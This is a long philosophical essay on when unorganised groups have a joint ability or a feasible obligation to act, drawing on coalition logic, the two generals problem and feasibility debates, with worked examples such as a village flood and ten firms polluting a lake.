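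A defender of Pinkert could say that the rescuers became able to save the whole crew only along the way, once most of the crew was safe. But we don't describe individuals like this. A climber who reaches the top of a cliff nearly every time she tries was able to climb it all along, even if she can see no further than the next hold and would have bet against herself at the bottom.

The rescuers in Small Steps come to believe, as they go, that they can finish. In Hopeful Small Steps, the rescuers only hope that their individual actions will add up to a rescue. The actions do add up, and, as in Small Steps, the rescuers would also have succeeded in a range of similar situations. Wringe concludes that a state weaker than belief can sustain a significant achievement by a group.

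This example counts against only part of Pinkert's definition. A rescuer who merely hopes to save a swimmer may still be sure that the swimmer will drown unless she holds the rope, and immediate ability requires no more of her than that. On his definition, hope is insufficient only in the mediated and recursive cases, where the members have to believe that the first step will make them able to go on. The hopeful rescuers also each have certain actions in mind and want them to contribute to the rescue. The people in the offices don't, so hoping to get out would not help them. Wringe's cases make it plausible that a group can do something without its members being confident of success, but they don't count against the view that the members need some idea of what to do.

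### Can pessimism cancel a group's duty?

Even if a group can, in one sense, do something without the right beliefs, its members might still have an excuse for not doing it. They might say, "We couldn't have done it, because we didn't see how." Wringe denies, for two reasons, that this is a good impossibility excuse.

One reason comes from how we treat individuals. A father is obliged to bring his son a birthday present from a work trip. He has a free half-day before he travels home, but he is disorganised and never thinks of using it to shop. Wringe thinks the father could have bought the present, because he should have thought of it. Someone might object that a father can be expected to develop habits of attention, while an unorganised group can't develop any. Wringe answers that each member can become readier to notice when a common effort is needed, and that the practice of blaming people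 may help them do so.

Wringe's other reason concerns demoralised people, who may overlook an obvious solution. If this cancelled the group's obligation, one member could reduce the group's obligations, and her own share of them, by convincing everyone that nothing will work. Wringe accepts that discouraging people this way may be wrong, but he objects that it would be too easy a way to escape a serious obligation.

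However, people can often destroy a real ability just as easily. Someone who ought to be at a demonstration can lock himself in the bathroom and drop the key out of the window. An ambulance driver can let down her own tyres. They are then unable to do what they ought to have done, however easily they brought this about. We blame them for the earlier act, and we may expect them to make up for it. So we can't use the ease of the evasion to decide whether the demoralised members are still able to act, though it may help us decide whom to blame.

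Whether a pessimistic group can still act together depends on how the pessimism has affected its members. Suppose a river is rising and the residents of a village can keep the water out if they all stack sandbags. One man goes from door to door saying that nobody else will turn out. His neighbours still know what to do, and each may still think that the village will flood unless she helps, so they remain able to save it even on Pinkert's definition. But suppose he instead convinces them that the council sold the sandbags last year, when in fact the sandbags are in the church hall. Then no pattern of actions stands out to anyone as a way to save the village, and Pinkert would have to say that the residents have lost the ability to save it.

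Whether he would be right seems to depend on how easily the neighbours could discover the truth. If any of them could look into the hall on the way home, they are in the father's position and could have saved the village, though they may be blameless because they had no reason to doubt the man. If finding the sandbags would have taken a week, it is more natural to say that they could not have kept the river out. The demoralisation argument is therefore a weaker objection to the belief condition than the example of the father, which suggests that we should ask what the members could readily find out instead of what they already believe.

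### Being able "in principle" to combine

Anne Schwenkenbecher's later account of joint ability also does not require actual beliefs, but her earlier one was stricter. Her *Joint Moral Duties* (2014) describes a real accident in which a motorcyclist was trapped under a burning car. Passers-by tried to lift the car with too few people, failed, and tried again until eight of them raised it and saved his life. The rescue had what she calls epistemic simplicity. It was clear what needed to be done, what each person had to do and when they had succeeded, and there seemed to be a good chance of success. She made epistemic simplicity part of joint ability, so she judged joint ability to be "rather low" in scattered groups, such as the citizens of industrialised countries, and zero for a psychologist in China and a dairy farmer in southern France who are unaware of each other.

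In her book *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), Schwenkenbecher requires less. Two agents have the joint ability to produce an outcome if each can do a part, both parts can be done together, the two parts would produce the outcome, and the agents are "in principle capable of intentionally combining them". Collins considers this an improvement on Pinkert, because the agents don't need a single salient pattern or any particular beliefs about their contributions. But they must be in a position to perform their contributions *as* contributions.

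The psychologist and the farmer could combine their efforts if somebody introduced them. If that is enough for them to be able to do so "in principle", then hardly any two people lack joint abilities, and the people in the offices can get out after all, since they could combine their flicks of the switch if somebody told them to. The condition is more useful if it requires the agents to have some way to combine their efforts without outside help.

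Lawford-Smith introduced the case of the meat farm in *What 'We'?* (2015), which discusses claims that humanity or the affluent as a group has obligations to the poor. In the version that Schwenkenbecher discusses, as Albertzart reports it, some of a farm's customers fall ill, some have to travel and some receive produce from elsewhere as a gift, so they order less than usual. The farm has to close, although none of them planned this. Lawford-Smith used the example to argue against the idea that unorganised groups can be jointly able to produce such outcomes. Schwenkenbecher replies that the customers may have been able to close the farm even though they did not do so intentionally, because their ability depends on whether they could in principle have combined their actions on purpose.

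The accidental closure doesn't show whether the customers had the ability to close the farm. Someone who makes a lucky throw may not be able to play darts, while a man who knocks over a vase in his sleep could also have knocked it over on purpose. We have to ask what the customers could have done if some of them had wanted the farm to close.

Suppose the farm has 200 customers and needs 150 of them to stay in business. In one village, everyone queues at the farm on Saturday mornings. A customer who has turned against the farm can speak to the queue, and if she and 50 others cancel their orders, the farm will close. In another village, the farm delivers, and the customers don't know who else buys from it and can't find out. A customer there who turns against the farm can cancel her own order, but she can't do much more. Customers in both villages are equally able to cancel their orders, but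 those in the second have no way to reach one another. On this reading, Schwenkenbecher's condition resembles Pinkert's mediated ability, with a conversation as the first step, except that nobody has to believe in advance that the conversation will work.

Collins thinks even this condition is too strong, because some outcomes occur only if nobody aims at them. A standard price for milk, for example, might depend on people pursuing their own interests and ignoring the combined effect. She compares this to the ability to fall asleep, which people can exercise only unintentionally.

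People can often get round this problem by aiming at the outcome indirectly. Someone who can't fall asleep by trying can still turn off the light and lie down. If a crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox is accurate only when the guessers don't influence one another, they can agree beforehand not to confer. But people may be unable to bring about some outcomes even this way, because any thought of the outcome would spoil it. A group might still be able to produce such outcomes in Collins's broad sense, but this would not help to give the group a duty, since nobody could set out to fulfil it. Collins notes that Schwenkenbecher could use this argument to defend her own definition.

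### Knowing how to row together

Lifting a car takes little skill, but two people who want to row together need to know more than what each of them has to do. Birch (2018), in *Joint know-how*, uses the example of John and Barney Biglin, brothers whom Thomas Eakins painted in 1872 racing a two-man boat without a cox. John might know how to row in the stern seat and Barney in the bow seat, but the boat could still lurch from side to side because they pulled at different rates. On Birch's account, they jointly know how to row it if and only if each brother knows how to do the following, under conditions that are compatible with what the other needs:

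- row in a way that deliberately makes his movements easy for the other to predict and follow;
- predict and monitor what the other is doing, and adjust to it so as to prevent failure, provided that the other is making himself easy to follow.

Birch supports this with research on people learning to coordinate. When skilled rowers first learned to row as a pair, the one in the stern rowed less variably and at a more constant rate. Pianists playing duets moved their heads in time and raised their fingers higher when they couldn't hear the piano.

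Unlike Pinkert, Birch does not require the partners to have beliefs about what they need to do to succeed. Two rowers, John and Barney, still know how to row together even if John secretly and wrongly thinks that Barney is incompetent. They also don't need to settle every movement in advance, because they can correct their strokes as they go.

Birch's account seems to make joint know-how impossible to acquire, because people must already know how to practise together in order to practise. Birch replies that generally competent people can already do some very simple things with a partner, such as raising and lowering their oars in time, and can build on these. This reply also helps with Albertzart's worry that joint deliberation presupposes a joint ability. Deliberation does presuppose one, but most people who share a language can already hold a conversation with a stranger.

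Know-how is still different from ability. If someone steals their boat, the Biglins keep their joint know-how but lose the specific ability to row. In *Joint Abilities, Joint Know-how and Collective Knowledge*, Miller (2019) treats joint abilities as belonging to individuals, who hold them jointly and use them in certain kinds of joint action. Some are epistemic, meaning that people who exercise them come to know something together. Miller thinks much scientific knowledge depends on these. Epistemic abilities also matter for groups that don't yet know what to do, since villagers who can't find their sandbags may still be able to organise a search.

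### What millions of strangers would have to know

Birch thinks that his account extends naturally to small groups. Each of three rowers would have to follow the other two, which makes six relations. In general, if each of *n* people has to follow everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1) relations. That is 56 for a crew of eight and almost a trillion for a million people, so a whole country could not realistically meet such a requirement.

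The usual conditions for joint action are also very demanding. Schwenkenbecher adopts Philip Pettit and David Schweikard's account, on which each participant must believe that the others intend to do their parts, and must intend to do her own because she believes this. The participants must also believe in common that these conditions hold. Nobody can have a separate belief about each of a million strangers, but a resident can believe that enough people will have their injections, and published figures can give her evidence for this.

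Strangers can also coordinate without keeping track of one another. Birch mentions two drivers who keep to the left and pass each other at night without looking. He also discusses what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls prepackaged cooperation, as when two people paint a house by doing different rooms on different days. Birch doesn't think such cases involve joint know-how, because the people need not respond to each other. But that also makes this kind of cooperation suitable for a very large group, since each person only has to know her own part, provided that the parts already fit together.

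For the vaccination campaign, it seems to be enough that each resident can easily find out what she is supposed to do, and that it would help to end the epidemic if enough others did the same. The health minister can tell her both in a leaflet. She doesn't need to know who the others are or believe that her injection is indispensable.

An evacuation requires more. Suppose that a million people have one day to leave a coastal city by four roads. Any one person could take any of the roads, but if most people choose the same one, few of them will get out in time. Many ways of dividing the traffic would work, but residents thinking separately at home have no way to settle on one. For this task, Pinkert is right that one pattern has to stand out. An official can make it stand out by announcing a road for each postcode, and the residents don't need to know one another.

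Advance instructions are less useful when a task changes as people carry it out. *Collective Practical Knowledge Is a Fragmented Interrogative Capacity*, drawing on work by Tufekci, gives the example of protest movements in the Middle East after 2011. Social media allowed large groups to coordinate their protests, so the movements could grow without developing the organisational know-how they needed to maintain resistance, and this was part of the reason they failed. People need only a time and a place to fill a square, but to hold out against a government for months they also have to respond to what it does, and the message that brought them there on the first day can't include instructions for that.

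## What do formal models of group power show?

A million people can leave a coastal city by four roads in one day, in the sense that some way of dividing the traffic would get them all out in time. Logicians and computer scientists have defined this sense of "can" precisely. In their models, each person has a list of possible actions, and a rule determines the outcome from everyone's choices. The models leave out most of what matters in real groups, but they let researchers prove what follows from a definition of group power.

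### Power against all opposition

Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, developed coalition logic to analyse social procedures such as voting. A coalition in this logic is any set of the people in the model, whether or not they have agreed on anything. It can secure an outcome if and only if there is some combination of actions by its members that produces the outcome whatever everyone else does. Write *a* for a combination of actions by the members of coalition *C*, *b* for a combination of actions by everyone else, *o*(*a*, *b*) for the result, and *X* for the set of results that count as success. Then:

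*C* can secure *X* if and only if ∃*a* ∀*b*: *o*(*a*, *b*) ∈ *X*

Here "∃" means "there is", "∀" means "for every" and "∈" means "belongs to".

The order of the first two symbols matters. Ada and Ben have agreed to meet this afternoon, but they forgot to say where, and their phones are dead. Each can go to the station or to the museum:

| | Ben goes to the station | Ben goes to the museum |
|---|---|---|
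| **Ada goes to the station** | they meet | they miss each other |
| **Ada goes to the museum** | they miss each other | they meet |

Ada can't secure a meeting, because neither of her actions guarantees one. But for each action Ben might take, she has one that would lead to a meeting. This weaker condition reverses the order of the symbols to ∀*b* ∃*a*. It resembles a conditional individual ability, since Ada could meet Ben if she knew which action he was taking.

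In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman apply the stronger condition to processes that take many steps. In their game, a "protagonist" picks actions for all the members of the coalition at every step, and an "antagonist" then picks actions for everyone else. The coalition can secure a result if the protagonist has a strategy that always wins. In one of their examples, a train must ask a gate controller for permission to enter a crossing. The train and the controller can together ensure that the train eventually enters, but neither can ensure it alone, because the controller may refuse every request and the train may never ask.

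Pauly also proved that what people can secure separately does not determine what they can secure together. His proof compares two small games, which one can picture as two vaults. The first opens only if two clerks turn their keys at the same moment. The second has the same two keyholes, but its bolt is jammed. At either vault, each clerk can keep the door shut by not turning her key, and neither can open it alone. The clerks therefore have the same individual powers at both vaults, but together they can open only the first. This supports Collins's claim that a list of what each person could do alone leaves something out. It does not refute Lawford-Smith's account of the piano removers, because she asks what each man can do assuming the others do their parts.

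### When the group includes everyone

If the coalition includes everyone in the model, nobody remains to choose *b*. The phrase "whatever everyone else does" then rules nothing out, and the definition shrinks to:

Everyone together can secure *X* if and only if ∃*a*: *o*(*a*) ∈ *X*

In words, some combination of the players' choices would produce the outcome. Ada and Ben are the only people in their game, so together they can secure either a meeting or a failure to meet. The same holds for any game. Alur and colleagues point out that their operator for the set of all players corresponds to plain possibility, and Pauly remarks that every game is a "dictatorship of the masses", because the players together have a strategy for every outcome.

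So on this definition, a group with no outsiders can do anything that some combination of its members' choices would bring about. The three people behind the faulty electronic locks can get out, although none of them suspects that the light switches are involved. Everyone on Earth can think of the same ten-digit number tonight without communicating. A campaigner who used this definition when she said that humanity can end poverty would be claiming only that some combination of human choices would end it.

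The collapse depends on determinism, the assumption that a combination of actions by everyone always has a single outcome. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) lists this as one of three assumptions of the standard models and presents a logic that does without them. If a throw of the same kind sometimes hits the bull's eye and sometimes misses, determinism fails, and the fifty philosophers can't secure fifty hits, because no combination of throws guarantees them. A modeller can get the same effect by adding Nature as a player who never joins a coalition. The group then needs a pattern of actions that works whatever Nature does, which is an all-or-nothing version of robustness.

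Another assumption is that people's choices don't restrict one another, so if one coalition can do one thing and a separate coalition can do another, both can happen at once. This assumption fails for the bank's depositors, who can't all withdraw their savings at once. The remaining assumption is that every coalition always has some joint action available. Dropping all three makes the models more realistic, but it would not help with the case of Ada and Ben, which involves no chance and no conflict between their actions.

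For smaller groups the definition is often too strict. Three walkers may be able to raise a fallen trunk, but if a fourth person is standing nearby, the definition implies that they can secure this result only if they would succeed even with him sitting on the trunk, which he may be very unlikely to do. Modellers who use the definition treat anything an outsider might do to interfere, however unlikely, as a limit on the group's power, but they count any helpful action a member might take as part of that power.

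### Choosing the same plan

Hearing that they have the power to meet would not reassure Ada and Ben. Each is happy to go to either place and knows that they will meet if they choose the same one, but neither can tell which one the other will choose. This difficulty doesn't arise in Alur and colleagues' model, because a single protagonist chooses for both.

The difficulty grows quickly with numbers. Let *n* people each pick one of *k* equally good plans, and let them succeed only if they all pick the same one. The definition gives the whole group the power to succeed however large *n* and *k* are. But if they pick independently and at random, there are *k*ⁿ equally likely combinations, of which only *k* succeed, so the probability of success is:

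*k* / *k*ⁿ = 1 / *k*ⁿ⁻¹

If each person independently picks a good plan at random, and the group succeeds only when everyone picks the same one, two people with two plans succeed half the time. Ten people succeed once in 512 attempts with two plans and once in 262,144 with four. Adding good plans makes success less likely, and the group is certain to succeed only when there is just one. Pinkert's condition of a single salient pattern describes this sort of case.

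People seldom choose entirely at random, and a shared leaning towards one plan makes them more likely to match. If each of the ten independently picks the first of two plans nine times out of ten, they will all match about 35 per cent of the time, compared with one time in 512 if they choose at random. That is still a low success rate for a group that supposedly has the power to succeed.

In *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (2007), Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance criticised coalition logic, arguing that the existence of a successful combination is enough only if the members can communicate freely and agree on it. Assuming that they can does little harm for a committee that can talk before it votes, but it matters a great deal for an unorganised group, whose members may have no way to agree on anything.

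### Strategies that people know will work

One way to improve the definition is to count only strategies that people could knowingly follow. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, use the example of a robber who doesn't know the code to a safe. He would always open it if he followed the rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if the code is 00001, type 00001; and so on". Alternating-time temporal logic assumes that players can see the whole state of the world, so it implies that the robber can open the safe. But he can't follow the rule, because he can't tell which situation he is in. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore allow only "uniform" strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart.

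This restriction is not enough. If the code is 23087, then "type 23087, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy that would open the safe. The robber even knows that some such strategy would work, since he knows that the safe has a code. But he doesn't know which one. Let *q* stand for any situation that he might be in, for all he knows, and *s* for a uniform strategy:

- He knows that there is a strategy that works: ∀*q* ∃*s*: *s* works in *q*.
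- There is a strategy that he knows to work: ∃*s* ∀*q*: *s* works in *q*.

The robber satisfies the first condition but not the second. Jamroga and Ågotnes call the knowledge required by the second condition "constructive", after the view in mathematics that proving something exists requires being able to produce it.

When several people act together, we also have to ask which of them need this knowledge. A gang of robbers who can talk beforehand can pool what each has found out. If they have to act at once and in silence, it would be better for each to be able to identify the same strategy, know that the others can identify it too, know that they all know this, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge.

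Sometimes one party identifies the strategy and another carries it out. In another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's examples, a company wants to start production but doesn't know whether the economy is bad, the market favours small firms or a few large firms dominate it. One consultant can tell only whether large firms dominate, and another can tell only whether the economy is bad. If the market favours small firms, neither consultant can identify the right strategy alone, but by sharing what they know they can rule out the other two possibilities and tell the company what to do.

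Jamroga and Ågotnes simplify too. Their agents choose without remembering what happened earlier, always know which actions are open to them, and are never wrong about what they think they know. A more important limitation for unorganised groups is that Ada and Ben can know a successful strategy and still miss each other. It is common knowledge between them that they will meet if they both go to the station, and also that they will meet if they both go to the museum, but they may still choose different places.

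### Reasoning separately towards one plan

Ghaderi and colleagues define joint ability to take account of this problem. Each agent starts with all the strategies she could follow and discards any for which she has a better one. One strategy is better than another if she believes that it succeeds whenever the other does, but does not believe the reverse. She then compares the remaining strategies again, assuming that the other agents will follow only strategies they would have kept, and continues until nobody has anything left to discard. The agents are jointly able to reach the goal if and only if *every* combination of the remaining strategies succeeds.

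Neither the station nor the museum is the better choice for Ada, because the right one depends on where Ben goes, and Ben is in the same position. So no strategy is ruled out, and because two of the four combinations fail, they are not jointly able to meet. If a flood closes the only road to the museum, each has one strategy left and they become able to meet. In coalition logic, by contrast, the group of everyone can never gain a power by losing an option.

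A group can also become able to do something because its goal gets harder. Ghaderi and colleagues show this with abstract actions, but a concrete example also works. Petra is on a hill and can see whether a bridge is standing. Viktor is driving towards the bridge in the dark and can't see it, but he knows that Petra can. She either lights a lamp or leaves it unlit. Viktor sees which she has done, then either crosses the bridge or takes a long detour. They have never agreed what a lit lamp means.

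The easy goal is for Viktor to cross if the bridge is standing and to take the detour if it is down. The hard goal adds that the lamp must be lit if the bridge is standing and dark if it is down, perhaps because of a local regulation. Viktor has four strategies:

| Viktor's strategy | When it achieves the easy goal | When it achieves the hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | bridge standing | bridge standing, lamp lit |
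| Always take the detour | bridge down | bridge down, lamp dark |
| Cross only if the lamp is lit | standing and lit, or down and dark | standing and lit, or down and dark |
| Cross only if the lamp is dark | standing and dark, or down and lit | never |

If they have the hard goal, crossing only when the lamp is lit succeeds wherever any of Viktor's other three strategies does, and in at least one further case, so he discards those three. Petra knows the state of the bridge, so she discards whichever action would break the regulation. Only one combination remains and it succeeds, so they are jointly able to achieve the hard goal.

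If they have the easy goal, no strategy of Viktor's succeeds in every case where another does, so he keeps all four. Petra has no reason to discard either of her actions, because each succeeds with some strategy of Viktor's with which the other fails. They are not jointly able to achieve the easy goal, because in one of the remaining combinations Petra lights the lamp to show that the bridge is safe and Viktor takes it as a warning.

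This result is surprising, because anyone who achieves the hard goal also achieves the easy one. In coalition logic, a group that can secure an outcome can also secure any less specific one. The regulation helps Petra and Viktor achieve the hard goal because it leaves only one plan that works. They could achieve the easy goal by following the same plan, but only if each thought of the regulation and expected the other to think of it, and the easy goal gives them no reason to do so.

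The account requires a lot of reasoning from the agents. Each has to consider every strategy open to her and work out which ones the others would discard, which is manageable for two people with a lamp but not for a million residents with four roads. The account also ignores probabilities. If a single remaining combination of strategies fails, the agents lack joint ability, however unlikely they are to choose it. Finally, the agents in the examples have no earlier conventions to rely on, although drivers on a dark road use conventions to pass each other.

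The examples also cover only agents who take turns and can see what the others have done. *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing*, by Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, extends the theory to agents who gather information as they go and who may act in private. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017) deals with people who have to move at the same time, as Ada and Ben do.

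### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

A working phone would solve Ada and Ben's problem, but whether a way of exchanging messages is enough depends on how much certainty people want, as the coordinated attack problem shows. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but if either attacks alone, his army will be destroyed. They have no plan to attack unless they hear from each other, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. They want a procedure that sometimes leads to an attack but never to an attack by one general alone.

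The first general sends the message "attack at dawn", but he doesn't know whether it has arrived. The second general receives it and sends a confirmation, but he can't be sure the first will attack, because the first may stay in his camp if the confirmation is lost. If the first general then confirms that he received the confirmation, he doesn't know whether that message has arrived, so he can't be sure the second will attack.

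No number of messages is enough. Suppose some procedure works, and consider an attack that follows the smallest number of delivered messages. The general who sent the last one can't tell whether it arrived, so he would have attacked even if the enemy had captured that messenger and every later one. The other general would then have attacked too, because a working procedure never has one general attack alone. So both would have attacked after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest. The number can't be zero, because without messages they have no plan to attack.

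In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) explained the result in terms of common knowledge. They proved that whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. Their other theorem, as restated in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, is that when communication is unreliable in the relevant way, it can never become common knowledge that a message has been delivered. The generals therefore can't have the common knowledge that a correct procedure requires for an attack.

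The proof relies on the word "never" and ignores how likely a messenger is to get through. Suppose each messenger independently has a 90 per cent chance of getting through. The first general can send ten with the same order and attack at dawn regardless, while the second attacks if at least one reaches him. The first will then attack alone only if the enemy captures all ten, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. This procedure fails the generals' strict test, but it would be odd to say that they can't coordinate an attack. So the result gives us a reason not to require common knowledge or guaranteed success for joint ability.

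How much assurance people need also depends on what happens to them if they act alone. A resident who has her injection and then finds that few others have had theirs has lost very little, and may have protected herself. A German soldier plotting against Hitler needed much better evidence about the others. He could hardly send ten messengers to get it, because there were informants everywhere.

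## Is a group unable to act if its members are only unwilling?

Ada and Ben want to meet, and the two generals want to win. If either pair fails, it is because each person knows too little about the other. Many other groups fail because too few of their members are willing to act, even though the members know what to do and could easily do it.

Suppose that ten firms discharge waste into a lake. The fish will recover if and only if all ten stop, and each firm can stop tomorrow by closing a valve. One director would like to save the fish, but the other nine refuse to close their valves. If a campaigner tells her that she ought to save the fish, she can truthfully reply that she can't. The nine open valves are part of her circumstances, like a locked door. Now suppose that all ten directors refuse, and together they tell the campaigner that they can't save the fish because none of them will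 close a valve. They seem to be confusing unwillingness with inability, like a man who says that he can't get out of bed because he has decided to stay there.

This is puzzling, because each of the ten directors can truthfully say that the other nine's refusals prevent her from saving the fish. Lewis's observation about "can" helps describe what has changed. When we ask what one director can do, we hold the other nine refusals fixed and leave hers open, whereas when we ask about all ten together, we leave every refusal open. But we still need a reason to leave open what the person or group we are asking about is willing to do.

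### Success if the agent tries

Political philosophers usually discuss this problem in terms of feasibility, which concerns what agents can do in practice. Stemplowska's *Feasibility* (2016) begins with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. A lecturer would never dance like a chicken in front of her students, whatever anyone offered her. The chance that she will do it is close to zero, but it is surely feasible for her, since she need only flap her elbows and strut about.

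Cases like this support a conditional account of feasibility. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success given that the agent tries. If nobody succeeds without trying, then:

P(success) = P(trying) × P(success | trying)

The upright bar means "given". On the conditional account, only the last factor matters. Suppose the lecturer would try to dance in one lecture out of 1,000, and would succeed whenever she tried. In an example that Stemplowska adapts from Brennan and Southwood, a man with no medical training has a guest who suffers a heart attack. Suppose he would certainly try to operate, but would save the guest only once in 1,000 attempts. The dance and the rescue are equally improbable, but on this account only the dance is feasible.

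Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith use two tests of feasibility. An action is infeasible if it conflicts with a "hard" constraint, which nobody could overcome. For example, no government can give every citizen more than the average income. Any other action is more feasible the more likely the agent would be to succeed if she tried, given the "soft" constraints, which people can change. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, discusses economic, institutional and cultural constraints of this kind, as well as people's psychology.

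### What people cannot do and what they will not do

The conditional account relies on a distinction between what people cannot do and what they will not do. Estlund uses this distinction to defend demanding theories of justice. He holds that a large degree of selfishness in human nature would not refute a theory that requires people to be less selfish. According to a note in the published version of *Feasibility*, he later argued that someone may be able to do something even if she cannot motivate herself to do it.

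Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, objects that Estlund relies on an ambiguous analysis of ability. Wiens argues that limits on motivation do restrict what justice can demand when people have tried in good faith to overcome them and failed.

Stemplowska agrees that people can't always make themselves try. Someone who has gone without sleep for long enough can't will herself to stay awake. But she doubts that good faith is a useful test. If good faith depends on how the attempt seems to the person making it, that person may be deceiving herself, as people often do when they "struggle" against a pleasant temptation. If it depends on what the person visibly does or gives up, we can still wonder whether she would have succeeded if she had really wanted to.

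Stemplowska suggests that we ask about incentives instead. A person is merely unwilling to do something if some conceivable incentive would get her to do it, even one that nobody could offer, such as immortality. If someone near collapse would fall asleep whatever the reward, she is unable to stay awake. Stemplowska makes an exception for conscience. Perhaps no incentive would get a decent person to commit murder, but that doesn't make her unable to. So we should ask how she would respond to incentives if she didn't think murder wrong.

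This test may seem too easy to pass. A woman who can't normally make herself approach a spider might do it if her child's happiness were at stake. Stemplowska concludes that the woman could have approached it all along but usually thinks it isn't worth the distress. She uses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between difficulty and cost. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult, but someone who likes the friend may not mind. Kissing a frog is easy, but most people would find it disgusting. Stemplowska thinks feasibility depends on difficulty, not cost. On this view, the directors can close their valves however much money they would lose.

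### What is it for a group to try?

On the conditional account, how feasible an action is for a group depends on how likely the group would be to succeed if it tried. Stemplowska thinks this leads to absurd results. In her example, which Collins later discussed, everyone who can touch their nose does so next Tuesday. The action is so easy that each person would almost certainly succeed if they tried, so the account implies that it is as feasible for 3 billion people to do this as for three. It also implies that this is more feasible than for a football team to carry out a plan to score a goal, which takes skill and luck. Anyone who chose policies this way would pursue world peace by having everyone treat one another kindly rather than by reforming the United Nations' peacekeeping force.

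A defender of the conditional account might reply that "everyone on Earth" is not an agent, so we cannot consider what would happen if it tried. Stemplowska answers in a note that we can describe the action as one for agent 1, agent 2 and so on up to agent 3 billion, and suppose that each of them tries.

But a group's trying may not be the same as each member's trying to do her part. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, considers people on a beach who see a swimmer drowning far out in a strong current. They can save her only together. They talk frantically about how to do it but don't find a way in time. They seem to have tried to save her. Aas denies that this means *each* of them tried to save her, since each knew that one person couldn't do it alone. Each tried only to help, and helping someone do a thing is different from doing it. For example, a man who encourages his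 friend to train for a race isn't himself trying to win it.

Aas concludes that the group itself tried. He thinks this isn't mysterious, because a group's trying can consist in its members being prepared to do their parts if the others do theirs. Collins reads him as saying that a group tries when all its members try, but members can be prepared to act if others will without yet acting.

The difference matters in the nose-touching case. If everyone merely became prepared to touch their nose provided everyone else did, probably nothing would happen on Tuesday, because nobody would know the others were prepared. Aas allows for this by holding that a group has an ability only if its members' readiness would make success sufficiently likely. People on a beach who share no language might therefore all be ready to help and still be unable to save the swimmer. So someone who accepts both the conditional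 account and Aas's view of trying can agree with Stemplowska that the nose-touching is infeasible.

### Stemplowska's constrained account

Stemplowska thinks the nose-touching is infeasible because the people don't know what to do. In her similar example about one person, someone is trapped in a room where pressing a certain stone would open a secret passage. The trapped person could easily press the stone, but has no reason to touch it and doesn't know what it does, so escaping is not feasible.

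On what Stemplowska calls the constrained account, a collective action is feasible if it meets two conditions:

- There are conceivable incentives, one for each person, that would make it likely that they all do their parts, or there would be such incentives if they didn't think their parts wrong.
- The people don't depend on the offer of these incentives to learn how to do the thing, or that it calls for their parts.

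The second condition is needed because an offer can reveal the answer. If someone promises the prisoner a million pounds to press the stone, she gains a motive but also learns something about the stone. The members of a group need not all understand the whole plan, as long as each knows that she has to do her own part. Stemplowska thinks that people are extremely unlikely to eliminate child prostitution, but that doing so may be feasible because everyone involved may be able to know what they have to do, which for customers, for example, is to stop.

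In Collins's version of the case, the aliens announce, in a message everyone can receive, that they will destroy the planet unless we touch our noses. The message gives people a motive, but people also learn from it what to do, so under Stemplowska's second condition we can't use it to show what they can do now. If the aliens had made the same plan but told no one how to stop them, we would have had just as strong a reason to touch our noses, but hardly anyone would have done so. Collins can accept this, because she doesn't think ability requires knowing one's part. She and Stemplowska disagree about this case mainly over knowledge, not unwillingness.

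Suppose that radio stations and village loudspeakers have announced the time every day for a month, and that everyone has heard but hardly anyone can be bothered. The second condition is no longer an obstacle, and Stemplowska, like Collins, would not count apathy as inability. The word "everyone" would still be a problem. Stemplowska says in the published version that the members' *combined* action must be likely, and she provisionally takes "likely" to mean a probability of at least 50 per cent. Even with the best incentives, some people would be asleep or forget. For 3 billion people acting independently to have an even chance of all succeeding, each person's chance of failing must be less than about one in four billion. It would be far more feasible for *nearly* everyone to touch their nose.

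Stemplowska also applies her account to a case of Estlund's about two doctors. A patient will die unless Slice operates on him and Patch stitches the wound, and an operation without stitches would make his death agonising. Each doctor is going to play golf, whatever the other does. Neither should treat the patient alone, so it is hard to say which of them acts wrongly. Stemplowska assumes that they can't communicate and that each has good reason to expect the other to be away. She concludes that saving the patient is not feasible for them. She compares them to two people in separate rooms who can save a life only if they both press the same one of 1,000 buttons.

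The people at the buttons, however, are willing to press the right one if they know which it is, whereas Slice and Patch would play golf even if each knew that the other was ready to treat the patient. Stemplowska's conclusion depends on her assumption that Slice and Patch can't communicate, which is not part of Estlund's description. If they are sharing a car to the golf course, they can find out anything they need to know, and her account implies that they can save the patient.

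### Ten firms, one lake

The directors at the lake also know what to do. Suppose that each of the other nine firms independently stops with probability 0.8. If one firm stops, the fish will recover only if all the other nine do too, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. If the probability for each firm is 0.5, the result is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. But if all ten stop, success is certain in either case:

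| Chance that each other firm stops | Chance of success if this firm stops | Chance of success if all ten stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 1 |

The middle column covers what one director can achieve. She has an even chance of saving the fish by closing her valve only if each of the other firms is about 93 per cent likely to stop. The last column covers what the ten can achieve together, and it never changes, because the firms' willingness doesn't affect what their valves can do. So a director may be right to say "I can't save the fish" even though the ten directors would be wrong to say "we can't".

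The directors may care about the fish despite the low figures. Suppose each values the fish at ten times what it would cost her to stop, and will stop if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If she thinks each of the others is 80 per cent likely to stop, the expected benefit is 10 × 0.13, or 1.3 times the cost, so she stops. If she thinks each is 50 per cent likely to stop, the expected benefit is only 0.02 times the cost, so she carries on. Ten directors who care equally about the fish may all stop or all carry on, depending on what they expect of one another.

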